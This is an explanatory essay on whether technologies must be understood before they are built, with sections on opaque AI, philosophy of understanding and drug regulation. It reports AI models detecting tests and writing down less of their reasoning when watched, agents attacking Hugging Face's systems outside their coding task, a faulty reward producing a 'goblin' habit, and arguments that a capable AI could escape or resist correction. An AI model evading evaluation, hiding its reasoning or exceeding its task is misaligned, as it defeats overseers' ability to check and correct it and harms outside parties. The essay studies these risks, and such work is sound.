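# Must a technology be understood before it is built, and by whom?

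## What it means to understand a technology

Whether people must understand a technology before they build it, or before they let others use it, is a question in ethics, the philosophy of technology and regulation. It arises when a device or treatment works but its makers, its users or both cannot explain how. There are examples in medicine, engineering, genome editing and artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think somebody should understand a technology first but disagree about who, and others think nobody has to. They disagree partly because they use the word "understand" differently. A pilot, an aircraft designer and a passenger can each claim to understand an aeroplane and mean different things.

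The chips that handle radio signals in 5G phones are hard to design, and engineers usually start from templates they trust and adjust them by trial and error. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead specified the behaviour they wanted and used deep learning, a kind of AI that learns from examples, to find within minutes a structure that would produce it. The team manufactured some of the chips, which outperformed existing designs, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. Many of the other designs did not work at all. Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer who led the research, said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (The Engineer, *AI confounds humans with improved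 chip designs*). The method has since received a grant of nearly $10 million, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

Whether such a chip should have to be understood before it goes into a phone depends partly on who would have to understand it: Sengupta's team, the phone manufacturer, a regulator or the phone's owner. It also depends on what they would have to understand, which might be why this odd shape passes the signal, how the chip will behave on a hot day, or how faster phones will affect the people who carry them. How well they would have to understand it matters too. Live Science points out that chips designed by people are often too complex for anyone to follow completely, so requiring complete understanding would rule out many of those chips as well. Finally, it depends on whether the understanding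 must come before research, building, release or wide use.

An understanding requirement, meaning any rule that a technology may not go ahead until some named group understands it, must therefore specify a step as well as a group. A technology can be released long after it is built, and AI companies have recently delayed both steps. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later its competitor Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two other measures,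 a pause on the general release of new advanced models and a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had earlier delayed releasing the finished first version of its model Claude by about six months because it was unsure of the safety properties.

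One reason to pause a technology at release is that nobody can test a system before it exists. But an unreleased system can already do harm, and Scripps News mentions AI models that breached other companies during testing. These pauses depended on safety and security, which a company might hope to establish without being able to explain how its model works, so strictly speaking none of them required understanding.

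### Understanding as an ability

*Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) defines understanding a technology as the ability to use a device to achieve a practical aim. "Use" here includes designing the device and thinking up applications for it. The definition adapts philosopher of science Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding, in which scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to explain it, not just when they know the theory.

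One analysis represents a device as a triple *t* = ⟨*X*, *P*, *a*⟩, in which a physical structure *X* produces a phenomenon *P*, which achieves a direct aim *a*. An ultimate aim *A* is not part of the triple, because one device can serve several ends. In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, *X* includes the magnets and coils, *P* is the resonance signal and the image it yields, *a* is a medical image of a set quality, and *A* is examining a body without cutting it open. On this analysis, people technologically understand an aim *A* if they can realise it by using some device *t*. A device is intelligible to a person, in a given context, if that person can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation without operating it. An MRI scanner is intelligible in this sense to a radiologist, who can foresee how a change in the radio pulses will affect the image without running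 the scan, but not to most patients.

This account has some difficulty with the radio chips. Sengupta's team had an aim and made a device that achieves it, so by the first criterion they understand the technology. De Jong and De Haro hold that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding. By the second criterion, the team seem not to understand it, if no human can look at the finished shape and see why it works. The account treats intelligibility as a precondition of the ability, so the two verdicts cannot both be right. The engineers probably understand their method of finding chips but not the particular chips it finds.

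### Three types, tested on a microwave oven

De Jong and De Haro's *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) divides technological understanding into three types, according to what is already settled when a person approaches the device. Each type has its own test, a set of "what if" questions the person should be able to answer.

A cook who wants a hot dinner from a microwave oven has a fixed aim and a fixed device. The cook needs operational understanding, which is being able to say what a technology will do when someone uses it in a given way. Testing this understanding means varying the circumstances and asking how the device will perform, for example if the meal is frozen instead of fresh or the oven runs at half power. Someone who can answer such questions and adjust the timer understands the oven well enough to cook with it, even if they have never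 heard of a magnetron, the tube that generates the microwaves.

An engineer at the factory starts with the same aim as the cook but has no oven yet. The engineer therefore needs design understanding, which is the ability to say how a technology would behave if someone changed its inner parts. For example, to say what would happen if the oven had no turntable, the engineer has to know that the waves bounce off the metal walls and settle into a pattern of strong and weak spots, so a dish standing still would come out hot in one place and cold in another. The engineer is reasoning from *X* and *P* to *a*, which the cook never has to do.

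For an innovator, neither the aim nor the device is settled. The microwave oven, for example, began as radar equipment that people repurposed to heat food. Functional understanding is the ability to say what a technology can do and which purposes it could serve, without knowing its inner workings. It is used to answer questions about appropriateness, such as whether a microwave oven would suit someone who wanted crisp bread instead of hot soup, or what would happen if a hospital replaced its kitchen with a row of these ovens. Answering them requires knowing that a microwave oven heats moist food fast and browns it badly, but not how its magnetron works. People who assess a technology's effects on society ask similar questions, so de Jong and De Haro think public debate mostly needs functional understanding.

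In practice the types overlap. A crane driver is an operator, but needs a little design understanding to know how the angle of the slings changes the weight the crane can safely lift. Each type also comes in degrees. Driving off-road takes more operational understanding than driving on flat tarmac, and the engineer who designs a smartphone needs more design understanding than the technician who repairs it. The more "what if" questions people can answer correctly, and the more specific the questions, the better they understand the technology. De Jong and De Haro hold that the threshold for understanding depends on a person's role and goals, but they offer no metric. A legislator drafting an understanding requirement would therefore still have to decide how many questions the makers of a technology must answer, and how hard those questions should be.

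### Working, predicting and controlling

Knowing that a technology works is different from understanding it. A motorist may usefully know that petrol will ruin a diesel engine, but de Jong and De Haro also require some grasp of why, at a depth that suits the person's role. Similarly, measurements on a radio chip establish that it performs but do not explain why. Some philosophers do not consider this a serious problem. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a view that scientists can establish that a system is reliable without understanding its inner workings.

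Prediction comes closer to understanding, and operational understanding consists largely of it. But someone who predicts only from past cases can't tell when changed conditions will make the prediction fail. Anyone who has watched people with umbrellas can predict that the next person with one will stay dry. They need some idea of how an umbrella keeps the rain off to foresee that it will do much less good in a strong wind, an example from de Jong and De Haro.

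Control is also distinct from understanding. Information that explains a phenomenon often helps people manipulate it, but either can occur without the other. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a security service whose image-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. If a human decides what happens next, they can look at the footage, see the mistake and take no further action. If the same system is inside an autonomous weapon out of radio contact, nobody can intervene. The service understands the system equally badly in both cases but controls it only in the first. Conversely, a programmer might understand a high-frequency trading program thoroughly but be far too slow to interrupt it.

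### Trained networks and degrees of opacity

In a program written line by line, a person decides each step, and another person can read the text and follow it. A neural network, by contrast, is a large collection of simple calculating units in layers, with a number, called a weight, on each connection between them. Its makers write a training procedure that feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. They know the procedure because they wrote it, but nobody writes the final weights, which determine what the network computes. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes this as a transfer of work from people, who used to choose the features of the data that a model would rely on, to the deep network, which constructs its own. Experts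 have trouble tracing these features back to anything they recognise from their discipline. Developers can usually read every weight, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes, but for many purposes a list of numbers is the wrong kind of explanation.

People can be ignorant of what a network has learned or of how it came to learn it, a distinction that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* credits to the philosopher Florian Boge. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even the designers of the training, with full access to the learning process, may not understand its dynamics, much as a baker can follow a recipe exactly without knowing why the dough rises.

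OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of the model GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and OpenAI had to investigate why, even though it had trained the model itself. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Staff eventually found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the scoring system meant to encourage this personality had tended to favour answers containing creature words, and that the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It had the same habit, which OpenAI curbed in its coding tool by adding an instruction. OpenAI could do this without knowing the cause, but needed to know it to remove the faulty reward and filter the training data.

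Philosophers call a system opaque when a given person, or anyone at all, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In Paul Humphreys's influential definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Read strictly, this makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everybody, so it is more useful to ask to whom a system is opaque and how hard that is to change. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller 2025) distinguishes three degrees. Opacity is shallow when a bank refuses a credit card and does not tell the applicant why, although it could find out. It is standard when the bank's own analysts do not know either, and deep when they could not possibly know.

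The degree of ignorance matters because the remedies differ. A duty to disclose will end secrecy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats that as a matter of ordinary legal reform. Disclosure helps much less when experts don't understand the technology either. The same paper describes a harder case, in which a model behaves differently under evaluation, so even an evaluator with all the weights and training logs may be unable to tell what it will do in use.

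How much AI must remain opaque is debatable. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, often because of their size, from systems that are opaque in principle, and they place virtually all models trained on large datasets in both groups. Calling these models opaque in principle seems premature, because the grounds for doing so include mathematics that people may not know yet, and further research could fill that gap. Interpretability researchers are trying to do this by explaining a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings.

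There are five main positions on whose understanding a technology needs. The first requires creator understanding, which means that the people who design and make a technology must understand how it works and what it will do before they go ahead. The second is that proven performance is enough, even if nobody can explain it. The third is that societal understanding comes first, meaning that the people a technology affects understand what it can do and what it may change. The fourth is that experts, regulators and users should divide the task. On this view, epistemic dependence is acceptable, in which people have good reason to believe something because experts know it, even though they cannot check it themselves. The fifth is that a technology may go ahead only when experts know it is safe and the public has agreed to it.

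## The case that creators must understand what they build

The demand that creators understand their machines is about as old as machines that learn. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that played checkers.

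The simplest such program rated each possible move by a fixed formula. It measured things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, multiplied each by a weight the programmer had chosen, and played the move with the highest total. A learning program also kept a record of past games. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and then resumed play with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it played markedly better than its programmer, who had written the learning procedure but not chosen the final weights, and who could be quite surprised by the resulting tactics.

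Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand anything they can build "sooner or later", but he worried that the understanding might come too late. A fast machine may finish its task before its makers have grasped what it was doing, and an off switch is little use to them if they don't know when to press it. He compared such makers to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no information from them about the position of his limbs. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games to launch missiles wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

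The factory is a slightly odd example, since its owner could fully understand its design and still go bankrupt. He lacks operational understanding more than design understanding, but Wiener's conclusion covers both. Wiener wanted understanding to keep pace with performance, which is a weaker requirement than having makers understand a machine before they build it. Keeping pace matters most for machines whose actions are too fast or too final to correct.

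Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known learning checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel was surely right that his program wanted nothing, but Wiener's argument did not depend on its wanting anything. People can lay down rules without working out everything that follows from them, just as a checkers player can know all the rules and still lose.

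For the next two decades events seemed to favour Samuel. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he judged that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified. He also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, because Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited and did not foresee how fast and complex they would become. Twenty years without disaster is good evidence about the computers of those years, but much weaker evidence about later ones that can do far more.

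### Prediction

Modern defenders of creator understanding have four main arguments, and the one closest to Wiener's concerns prediction:

1. A complex system can contain mechanisms that cause serious failures only in conditions its makers have not tested.
2. Makers who do not understand its inner workings can discover such a mechanism only by meeting those conditions.
3. Some failures are too harmful to discover that way.
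4. Makers should therefore not put a system where it could fail so badly until they understand its workings.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied this reasoning to AI in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another, and so cannot rule out harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Testing gives limited assurance because there are a huge number of possible "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and developers learn of each one only when somebody finds it. Good behaviour under test is also weak evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive. Amodei compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He admits that the same lack of understanding makes it hard to find solid evidence that the danger is real.

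Evidence from 2026 strengthens the point about testing. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. VandeHei and Allen report in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that such audits were becoming really hard and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

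A hacking incident in July 2026 is ambiguous evidence that creators must understand what they build. OpenAI had given a group of AI agents a coding benchmark to solve, but they instead attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, without being asked to. One agent had written in plain English that the attack was outside its task and that it should continue because its peers were doing it. People monitoring such notes more closely might have caught the attack without understanding the network's weights.

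Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training, they argue, selects whatever internal machinery produces good results, and many different goals could produce the same ones. Those goals may lead to different behavior once the system has new options. Evolution, for instance, gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and people then invented calorie-free sweeteners. Developers cannot see which goals they have produced. If the system were more capable than humanity, they would discover a mistake too late, because the system could prevent them from correcting it.

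Not knowing a system's goals supports the claim that nobody knows what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that everyone will die also requires that very few of the goals training might produce would let people survive, which they argue separately. A reader who rejects their near-certainty may still think the risk of building such a system is unacceptable.

A critic can object that understanding a technology is neither necessary nor sufficient for foreseeing its failures. Engineers find many faults by running a device until it breaks, and Samuel could not predict what his own program would play even though he knew how it worked. The objection is strong for failures that are small and frequent enough to learn from, but weak for rare catastrophes and for systems that behave differently when tested.

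### Repair

Hand-written programs, like learning machines, can become too complex for their makers to understand. In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described large programs that teams had written over many years. Most of the original programmers had left by the time such a program came into use. Their successors patched it, and no individual or small team could still explain how the whole program worked. Organisations kept relying on it for decisions whose criteria nobody knew. Weizenbaum thought the rules inside such a program became almost impossible to change, because any substantial alteration might break the system irreparably.

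One argument that creators must understand what they build concerns repair. Every complex system eventually needs repair, and people can reliably fix a fault only if they know what causes it and what else their change will affect. Creators who do not understand a system know neither, so they should not let others come to depend on it.

According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, AI developers steer models by "poking and prodding" them and watching the results, without knowing why an adjustment did or did not work. OpenAI's trouble with its models' goblin habit shows the limit of this method, since an added instruction could curb the habit but not remove its source.

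Yet people have kept many machines running without a theory of them. Hyperdimensional points out that for a long time they knew only that steam engines worked, and that the effort to explain them eventually produced thermodynamics. Software makers, unlike the owner of a broken engine, can also withdraw a faulty version and restore the old one without diagnosing the fault.

That remedy cannot undo harm already done, and it may be impractical if users have built their work around the new version. It also will not stop the same training from producing the same fault again, as happened with the goblins. So the argument from repair is sound for faults that are serious and keep returning. But it requires knowing only the cause of a particular fault, which can be much less than understanding the whole system.

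### Responsibility

Another argument is about blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias considered machines that go on learning after they leave the factory:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know the relevant facts about its behaviour and can control it.
2. With some learning machines, neither the maker nor the operator can know or control enough.
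3. For some of the harm these machines do, therefore, nobody is responsible.

This argument supports requiring creators to understand what they build only if we also accept that it is wrong to expose people to harm for which nobody will answer. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to do without such machines, and took the responsibility gap as a sign that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer fit.

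Many people will deny that there is a gap in responsibility. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict what it will do, but can be to blame for the harm it does because they chose to keep it. Similarly, a company can be to blame for releasing a product it knows it does not understand. The law can also make owners of dangerous animals and makers of some defective products pay for damage without proof of fault, a rule called strict liability.

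How well this works depends on the liability rule. Amodei wants to keep existing law, which holds AI companies responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under this fault-based rule, if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its model still does damage that nobody could have foreseen, the victim bears the loss. The rule may even reward ignorance, because a company that never investigates its model has fewer warnings to be blamed for ignoring. Strict liability would make the company compensate the victim regardless of fault, but no company could afford to do so after a catastrophe. Matthias's argument therefore supports strict liability and a duty to investigate at least as well as it supports a ban on opaque systems.

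### Accumulated ignorance

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain worries more about having many unexplained systems than about any single one. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he gave the name "intellectual debt" to what people take on when they use an answer that works and leave the explanation for later. Medicine has long done this. Aspirin dates from 1897, but by Zittrain's account nobody could explain how it works until 1995. Clinical trials made the debt tolerable in the meantime.

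Drug trials mostly test one drug at a time, but people take several. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Zittrain expects machine learning to spread this problem well beyond medicine, as one system's unexplained output becomes another's input and the incentive to look for explanations weakens. The argument is that nobody can test all the combinations, so a society that keeps adding unexplained systems will come to depend on a whole it can neither check nor correct, and that creators should therefore explain the systems they have already built before adding more.

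In one small example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents they did not fully trust to find out what other such agents had done. VandeHei and Allen report that there was so much evidence that the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents they themselves described as "often-unreliable".

Zittrain's own best-known example, however, weakens the case for putting the burden on creators. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers were using programs to price a book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times its rival's. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it climbed past $23 million. Each rule was a line long, and each seller could have understood his own perfectly. Nobody was watching how the two rules interacted, so requiring every creator to understand its own product would not have helped.

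Patients who took aspirin in 1910 got relief that a strict rule requiring understanding before use would have withheld for most of a century. A technology that nobody can yet explain can be worth using if the benefit is large, the risk is small and somebody is still working on the explanation. Zittrain's argument about intellectual debt supports limiting the total amount of such technology in use, and funding research to explain it, better than it supports rejecting each new case.

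### Before building, before release or above a threshold

These arguments support requirements of different strength. Yudkowsky and Soares want the strongest, a worldwide halt to building more capable AI. They suggest that international monitoring should cover anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They think restricting release would not be enough, because a sufficiently capable system could escape from the laboratory. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

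Justifying a ban on building requires both the argument from prediction and the claim that the first failure could be final. The arguments from repair and responsibility support only a rule against release, because they matter mainly once people depend on a technology or can be harmed by it. Under such a rule, makers could still build a system to study it, but the rule would also block the release of harmless technologies, including radio chips like those Sengupta's team designed. No such rule currently binds AI companies. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe. Rodriguez attributes such decisions to competition.

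A rule that creators must understand what they build is more defensible if it applies only above some level of power or irreversibility. That version fits Wiener's concern with actions too fast and final to correct, and it would stop a poorly understood autonomous weapon but not a poorly understood chip. Some laws already base a requirement on how a system is used instead of how powerful it is. Amodei notes, for example, that lenders must be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that work.

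A threshold has to be measured, though, and Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, although he still prefers "pacing" it to pausing. This problem is worse for a requirement to understand than for most rules, because makers who cannot tell what an opaque system can do may not know that it has crossed the line at which they were supposed to understand it.

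### Amodei's position, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Amodei came close to endorsing a threshold rule but did not propose one. He expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He thought interpretability would need another five to ten years to become a reliable way of diagnosing advanced models. On these estimates, the powerful systems would probably arrive before such a tool was ready.

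He nevertheless opposed requiring companies to run interpretability tests, "at least at this stage", because he thought nobody could yet say what the law should require. He wanted more research and a requirement that companies disclose their safety practices. He wrote that the technology's progress could not be stopped but could be steered.

Amodei can hold these views consistently because "totally ignorant" is a low bar. Someone who has identified a few of a model's mechanisms is no longer totally ignorant, and Amodei treats every such advance as worth having. But on that reading, his statement that total ignorance is unacceptable expresses a hope about research and gives nobody a reason to wait before building. His argument for restricting chip exports to China also fits poorly with his comparison of AI progress to a bus that can be steered but not stopped. He suggested that restrictions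 might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could "spend" part of it on getting interpretability ready before going on to truly powerful AI. If they can choose to do that, progress is not wholly beyond their control.

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still described humanity's passage through this period as "turbulent and inevitable", and complained about people who had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By June he wanted binding law. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei based the proposal on aviation regulation. A company could pass such tests without explaining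 how its model works, so he was asking companies to prove their models safe, and understanding them was one possible way to do that.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He conceded in the same essay that developers still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported. He proposed slowing development without halting it. A pause in 2023 would have achieved little, he explained, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He argued that researchers now had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to use some of that time for interpretability,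 according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In his November essay, Amodei went further in one respect, proposing a law that would block the "training or deployment" of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, the Associated Press reports. Because it covers training, such a law could apply before a model exists. The condition is still safety, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

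Anthropic gave this some substance by delaying its next model at least six weeks and saying it would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to let into the company might be able to check some of this, although thezvi doubts that they have had the same access as an employee. Thezvi also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if it could not. That is a serious omission in a promise to stop, because developers who understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models may not recognise when they should stop.

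## The case that proven performance is enough

Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require AI models to pass safety tests, but it would not require anyone to explain how the models work. Medicine has treated drugs in much the same way for decades. On this view, people may build and sell a technology if they have good evidence that it works and does little harm, and requiring an explanation as well mostly delays useful technologies. Supporters of this view see some value in explanations, but they think a careful test is a better guide to whether a treatment will help than a plausible story about why it should.

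### Drugs that nobody can explain

Since 1938 companies have had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe. Since 1962 they have also had to provide "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that it has the effect they claim. Neither law requires them to explain how the drug works. The FDA's labelling rules allow for drugs whose mechanism is unknown, and require companies to state this on the label. Companies do have to explain other things, such as what is in the drug, how they make it, and how the body absorbs and removes it.

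Estimates of how many drugs remain unexplained vary with what counts as an explanation. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (2012), Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cited existing estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which the drug acts) and up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. They then predicted likely targets and searched the literature for them, which left only 13 FDA-approved drugs without a known target. Completely unexplained drugs therefore seem to be rarer than people often suppose, although knowing which molecule a drug binds to may not explain why the patient gets better.

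Doctors began using lithium to steady the mood of people with bipolar disorder without knowing why it works. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, and he looked for it by injecting guinea pigs with substances found in urine. He used lithium only because it made one of these substances, uric acid, easier to dissolve. The animals became calm, possibly because the lithium was making them ill. Cade then gave lithium to ten manic patients, and in 1949 he reported striking improvements. His theory of mania was wrong, but trials beginning in Denmark in the 1950s supported the treatment, and the FDA approved it for mania in 1970. Researchers still disagree about why it works.

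People died before doctors learned to use lithium safely. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950. In the United States, several patients on low-salt diets had died after using lithium chloride in place of table salt, because the kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of sodium. Doctors eventually learned that the dose that treats mania is close to the dose that poisons, and they began to measure the lithium in patients' blood. They had gained what this report earlier called operational understanding, because they could predict what a given dose would do to a patient long before anyone knew what it did inside a brain cell.

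In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London built a general argument on cases like this. He thought that people who want medical AI to explain its diagnoses are borrowing a standard from fields such as structural engineering. Bridge engineers can say why a beam is as thick as it is and what would happen if it were thinner, because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors mostly don't, as the long mystery of how aspirin works shows. When they judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, they often rely on associations they couldn't fully put into words. An AI system that finds patterns without a theory is therefore less of a departure from ordinary medicine than it seems.

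London also argued that theories have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually refuted this. Researchers also gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but had to stop the trial early because more of those taking the supplements were getting the disease and dying. Drugs that enter development usually come with a reason why they should work, but by London's figures about nine in ten never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

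London concluded that where people only partly know the causes, they should care more about testing a system than about explaining it. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is easier to follow will miss some diagnoses, and London called that preference a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return. He still wanted regulators to approve each opaque system for a particular task, much as they approve a drug for a particular illness. Developers would first have to test the system on varied data sets and then compare it with ordinary care in patient trials, and hospitals would have to keep checking it afterwards.

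A well-known case tests this argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues were developing models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But patients with asthma had died less often than others in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a model could learn to rank them as low-risk. If doctors had used such a model to decide whom to send home, people could have died. Caruana's team chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

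London replied that the network's prediction was true, because asthma patients were less likely to die given the care that hospitals provided. The mistake, he argued, was using that prediction to decide who needed care. He concluded that a system should be tested for the exact decision it will inform. That is sound advice, but the test itself can be dangerous. A trial of the network as a guide to whom to send home might well have exposed the problem, but only by sending some asthma patients home. Caruana's team found the problem by reading a simpler model trained on similar data, at no risk to anyone. So even someone who accepts that testing should decide whether a system goes into use has a reason to look inside it first, since doing so can reveal which tests are too dangerous to run.

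### Reliability as a reason to believe

London's argument depends on how little doctors know about the body. The philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a more general defence of trusting results that nobody can trace. They start from computer simulations, such as those that forecast the climate or an epidemic, which take far more steps than a person could check in a lifetime. If people were entitled to believe a result only after checking every step that led to it, they could believe almost no simulation results.

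Their answer adapts reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. According to reliabilism, a person has good reason to hold a belief if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one. The customer doesn't need to know how the machine works. When the theory is applied to simulations, researchers may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy.

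This only helps if someone can tell which simulations are reliable. Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team, for instance, compared two quite different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other worked with whole populations.
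- A record of past successes and failures.
- The judgement of experts, which is weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Under classical reliabilism, a process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to have reasons to believe it is reliable. If a simulation of housing segregation needs random starting numbers and its generator produces numbers that aren't random, the results are worthless, however carefully someone checked the rest. Researchers therefore need reasons to trust their methods of checking as well. Those reasons depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. The contrast with understanding is less sharp than it first appears, because verification requires people who know what the equations are and how the program should solve them,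 which is a kind of creator understanding.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. They argue that if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff have good reason to believe that its next answer is right, whether or not they can follow it. They are also suspicious of programs designed to explain other programs, such as one that produces a heat map of the parts of a skin photograph that supposedly led to a diagnosis of cancer. The explaining program may be as opaque as the system it explains, and its heat map may be persuasive without showing what the system did. This objection doesn't apply to explanations that researchers have tested, for example by changing the highlighted part of the photograph and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

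Their position on transparency is hard to pin down, as *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out. At one point they argue that reliability does not require transparency, and at another that transparency is necessary for reliability but not sufficient. The sensible reading is probably that examining how a system works provides one more piece of evidence about whether it is reliable. A reliabilist can welcome that evidence without making it a condition of use.

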